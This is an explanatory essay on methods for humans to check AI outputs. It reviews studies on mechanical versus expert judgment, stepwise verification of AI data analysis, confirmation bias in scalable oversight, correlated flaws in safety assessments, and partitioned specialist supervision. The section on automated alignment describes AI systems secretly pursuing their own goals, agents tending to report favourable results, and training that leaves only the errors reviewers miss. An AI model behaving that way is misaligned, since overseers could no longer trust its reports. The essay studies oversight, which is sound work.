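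A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, separates the two skills. Expert doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression that combined the coded features did predict how long they lived, so the doctors had recorded useful information but failed to use it in their ratings.

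A regression has an advantage over a doctor because its weights are fitted to the outcomes it predicts. Dawes shows that a formula can do well without this advantage. He predicted how university staff would later rate psychology graduate students by giving equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. These predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. But the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56.

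Reviews of many studies give firmer evidence. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* drew on 136 comparisons and concluded that mechanical methods almost always equal or beat human judgment.

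In more than half of the studies, the formula had no substantial advantage over expert judgment. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74% of the firms, while statistical models of their own judgments correctly classified 72%. The officers' advantage is disputed, because the psychologist Lewis Goldberg later rescaled the financial data and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

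The comparisons also assume that the expert and the formula have the same information. An auditor who notices that half the flattering answers came from one broken test account has a good reason to overrule the calculated ΔP, because nobody coded which account each answer came from. These studies mostly concern predictions about individual people or firms from several measurements, whereas an auditor wants to know how two features are related. They support the general idea of having people code the features and software combine the codes, but they don't show how much this would improve an audit of AI.

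### Checking an analysis step by step

Another kind of decomposition keeps one person in charge and divides the AI's work into steps that are easier to check. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues tested this with 18 people who regularly analysed data, most with at least three years' experience (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024).

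Each participant used three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo. The first worked like an ordinary chatbot, attempting the whole analysis at once. The stepwise tool divided the task into small goals. For each goal, it showed its assumptions, which the user could edit, and then wrote and ran the code. The phasewise tool covered the whole task in three phases, with all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code.

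The researchers chose and altered six tasks so that the AI got each one wrong in all ten trial runs with every tool. One task asked for the most popular Korean dramas with only one genre. The AI counted "Unknown" as a genre and ignored some extreme vote counts. Participants knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. When they said they had finished, a researcher checked the result and gave a hint if a mistake remained.

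Participants did 36 tasks with each tool.

| | Whole task at once | By phase | By step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed after participants said they had finished | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The differences in hints and completion time were not significant. Participants felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools, and said it was easier to check and correct the analysis. But they felt more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise tool than with the chatbot.

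Users clearly felt more in control, but there's no good evidence that they caught more errors. The study was too small to rule out a benefit. If each hint represents a separate task, the stepwise tool reduced premature finishes by 14 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 points. Any benefit may not come from the steps alone, because both new tools, unlike the chatbot version, also let users question the AI about its code and run side queries on the data.

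Those extra features sometimes revealed what the steps alone would not. One participant found the "Unknown" genre in the phasewise tool's summary of the data. Another felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step, which is reasonable only if the inspections were good. Every analysis in the experiment contained errors, so the study also can't show whether dividing the work makes people reject correct analyses more often.

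### When the judge has already seen the answer

Analysts can check code by running it, but it is harder to check an AI that knows more than the person judging it. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods with people who knew the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants guessed alone, then questioned a chatbot whose direct answer was right for three of the four questions. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

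Participants got 71% of the answers right, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's direct answer. They corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers but rejected about 103 of its 576 right ones. The 72 corrections weren't all due to good judgment. In 20 of them, the chatbot's replies during the conversation had included an argument for the correct answer. In 40 others, participants had found contradictions in its replies, pieced together the right answer from several of them, or both.

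Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong and did not detectably reduce accuracy on the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. Telling participants about a possible bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

The second experiment tested decomposition more directly. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also got a list of smaller questions that the AI suggested looking into. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, so the lists didn't help. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. Among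 the other 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, there was no significant difference.

The smaller questions were often poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to steer a non-expert's research in a useful direction. In one example from the study, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed only in the verb. Two of the AI's six questions asked what the two verbs meant, but another asked whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". That question was easy to answer but couldn't help anyone choose between the translations, because both had the same opening.

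Such a check could still make a person more confident, because it confirms part of what the AI wrote. Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims may have raised people's confidence in its final answer.

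Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether hiding the AI's answer helps. Hiding it in an audit has little downside, though, because the person who looks up the verb doesn't need to know which translation the AI chose.

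Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people giving their own answer when they already knew it and accepting the chatbot's answer when they didn't. That strategy will work less well as AI systems come to know nearly everything their judges know.

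### When the pieces share a flaw

Even when all the smaller questions are answered well, the answers still have to be combined. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider what happens when AI agents do most of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

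They object partly because some of the smaller tasks still require judgments on which experts disagree. For example, researchers may train a model to misbehave and test a safety method on it. Someone then has to decide how relevant the result is to the new system, which nobody trained to misbehave. If that person overestimates the result's relevance, the whole assessment may be wrong. Dividing the judgment can still help if each smaller judgment is easier than the original, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is unclear how often that is true.

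The flattery audit has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The coders need a rule for whether reassuring a frightened user counts as flattery. If the rule is bad, they can all apply it consistently and still get a misleading ΔP.

The other part of the objection applies even when each report is sound. Reports often share methods and assumptions, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chatbot flatters users in a harmful way, and two teams test it with the same automatic flattery detector. There is a 20% chance that the detector can't recognise this kind of flattery, in which case every test comes back clean. If the detector works, a test of a harmful chatbot still comes back clean 10% of the time by chance. Tests of a harmless chatbot always come back clean.

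For a harmful chatbot, the chance that one test comes back clean is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28%

Someone who treats the two tests as independent will multiply 28% by 28% and get about 8%. But both tests use the same detector, so the correct figure is

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 21%

The table shows how likely the chatbot is to be harmful after one or more clean reports.

| Clean reports | Treated as independent | With the shared detector |
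|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 17% |

The second report reduces the risk by about 5 points, and the next eight reduce it by less than one point in total. More reports can't bring it below 16.7%, however many there are, because they provide no test of whether the detector works. A single report from a second team would bring the risk down to 7% if that team used a different detector with flaws unrelated to the first one's.

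Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be particularly prone to this problem. Copies of the same model share their training, so they may make the same mistakes, such as tending to report favourable results. Human reviewers also share blind spots, and training an agent to win their approval can leave mainly the errors they miss. A team could rely on only a few key reports to make the connections easier to work out, but it would then have to trust whoever chose the reports.

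A team can also model the connections explicitly. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compares two versions of a computer program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. One version wrongly treated the observations as independent for any given disease. The other represented their connections with a belief network, a diagram of how each item's probability depends on the others. The evaluation concluded that modelling the connections was worth the cost.

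Bowkis and colleagues suggest that belief networks may help with safety assessments too. However, pathologists can learn which observations go together by studying many past patients, while there are no comparable records of advanced AI systems that turned out to be safe or unsafe. In the example, someone would have to know that the two teams used the same detector and roughly how likely it was to fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some shared flaws will be unknown to everyone involved. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often real assessments are overconfident for this reason.

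### Specialists who can only rule answers out

When no single person can judge an AI's answer, several specialists may each be able to judge part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to combine their judgments without asking any of them for the full answer. For example, a heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but can often say that it isn't a heart disease.

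Suppose an AI has to choose among four diagnoses, each from a different field of medicine. For each case, the researchers pick one of the four fields at random and ask a specialist whether the diagnosis belongs to it. If the specialist says no, they have a rejected option. An AI that gave the right diagnosis will never have chosen the rejected option. An AI that gave a wrong one will have chosen it a third of the time on average, because the specialist was equally likely to reject any of the three wrong options. If the AI's choice matches the rejected option in 10% of cases, it must therefore be wrong in about 30%. In general,

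accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where K is the number of options and q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the rejected one. Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Each rejection carries less information than a known correct answer, so more are needed. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, about 390 rejections give the same precision as 100 known answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes about 7,100. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, estimates from rejections alone had a standard deviation of about 16 points. On a much larger set of medical abstracts, they averaged 69%, close to the 70% from known answers. Combining rejections with known answers made the estimates more stable.

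The noise matters even more to an auditor comparing the AI's accuracy for two groups of users. If accuracy is around 70%, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points with 100 known answers per group and about 13 points with 100 rejections per group.

This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, because each specialist answers only a question within their own field and the rule for combining the answers comes with a proof. The proof assumes that the researchers pick the fields at random, that the fields don't overlap, and that specialists are reliable when they reject an option. If specialists wrongly rejected 10% of the cases that belong to their field, and the AI were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, the estimated accuracy in the example with four diagnoses would fall from 70% to about 64%. Specialists with the same training might also make the same mistakes, and collecting more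 of their rejections wouldn't correct the estimate.

Yin and colleagues produced the rejections in their experiments from answer keys, so they haven't tested how reliably real specialists would make them. The method also requires questions with a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is right. It could measure how often an AI gives the correct diagnosis. But it has no obvious way to determine how far results from a deliberately misbehaving model apply to a new model, because no specialist can rule out an answer that experts across the field still dispute.
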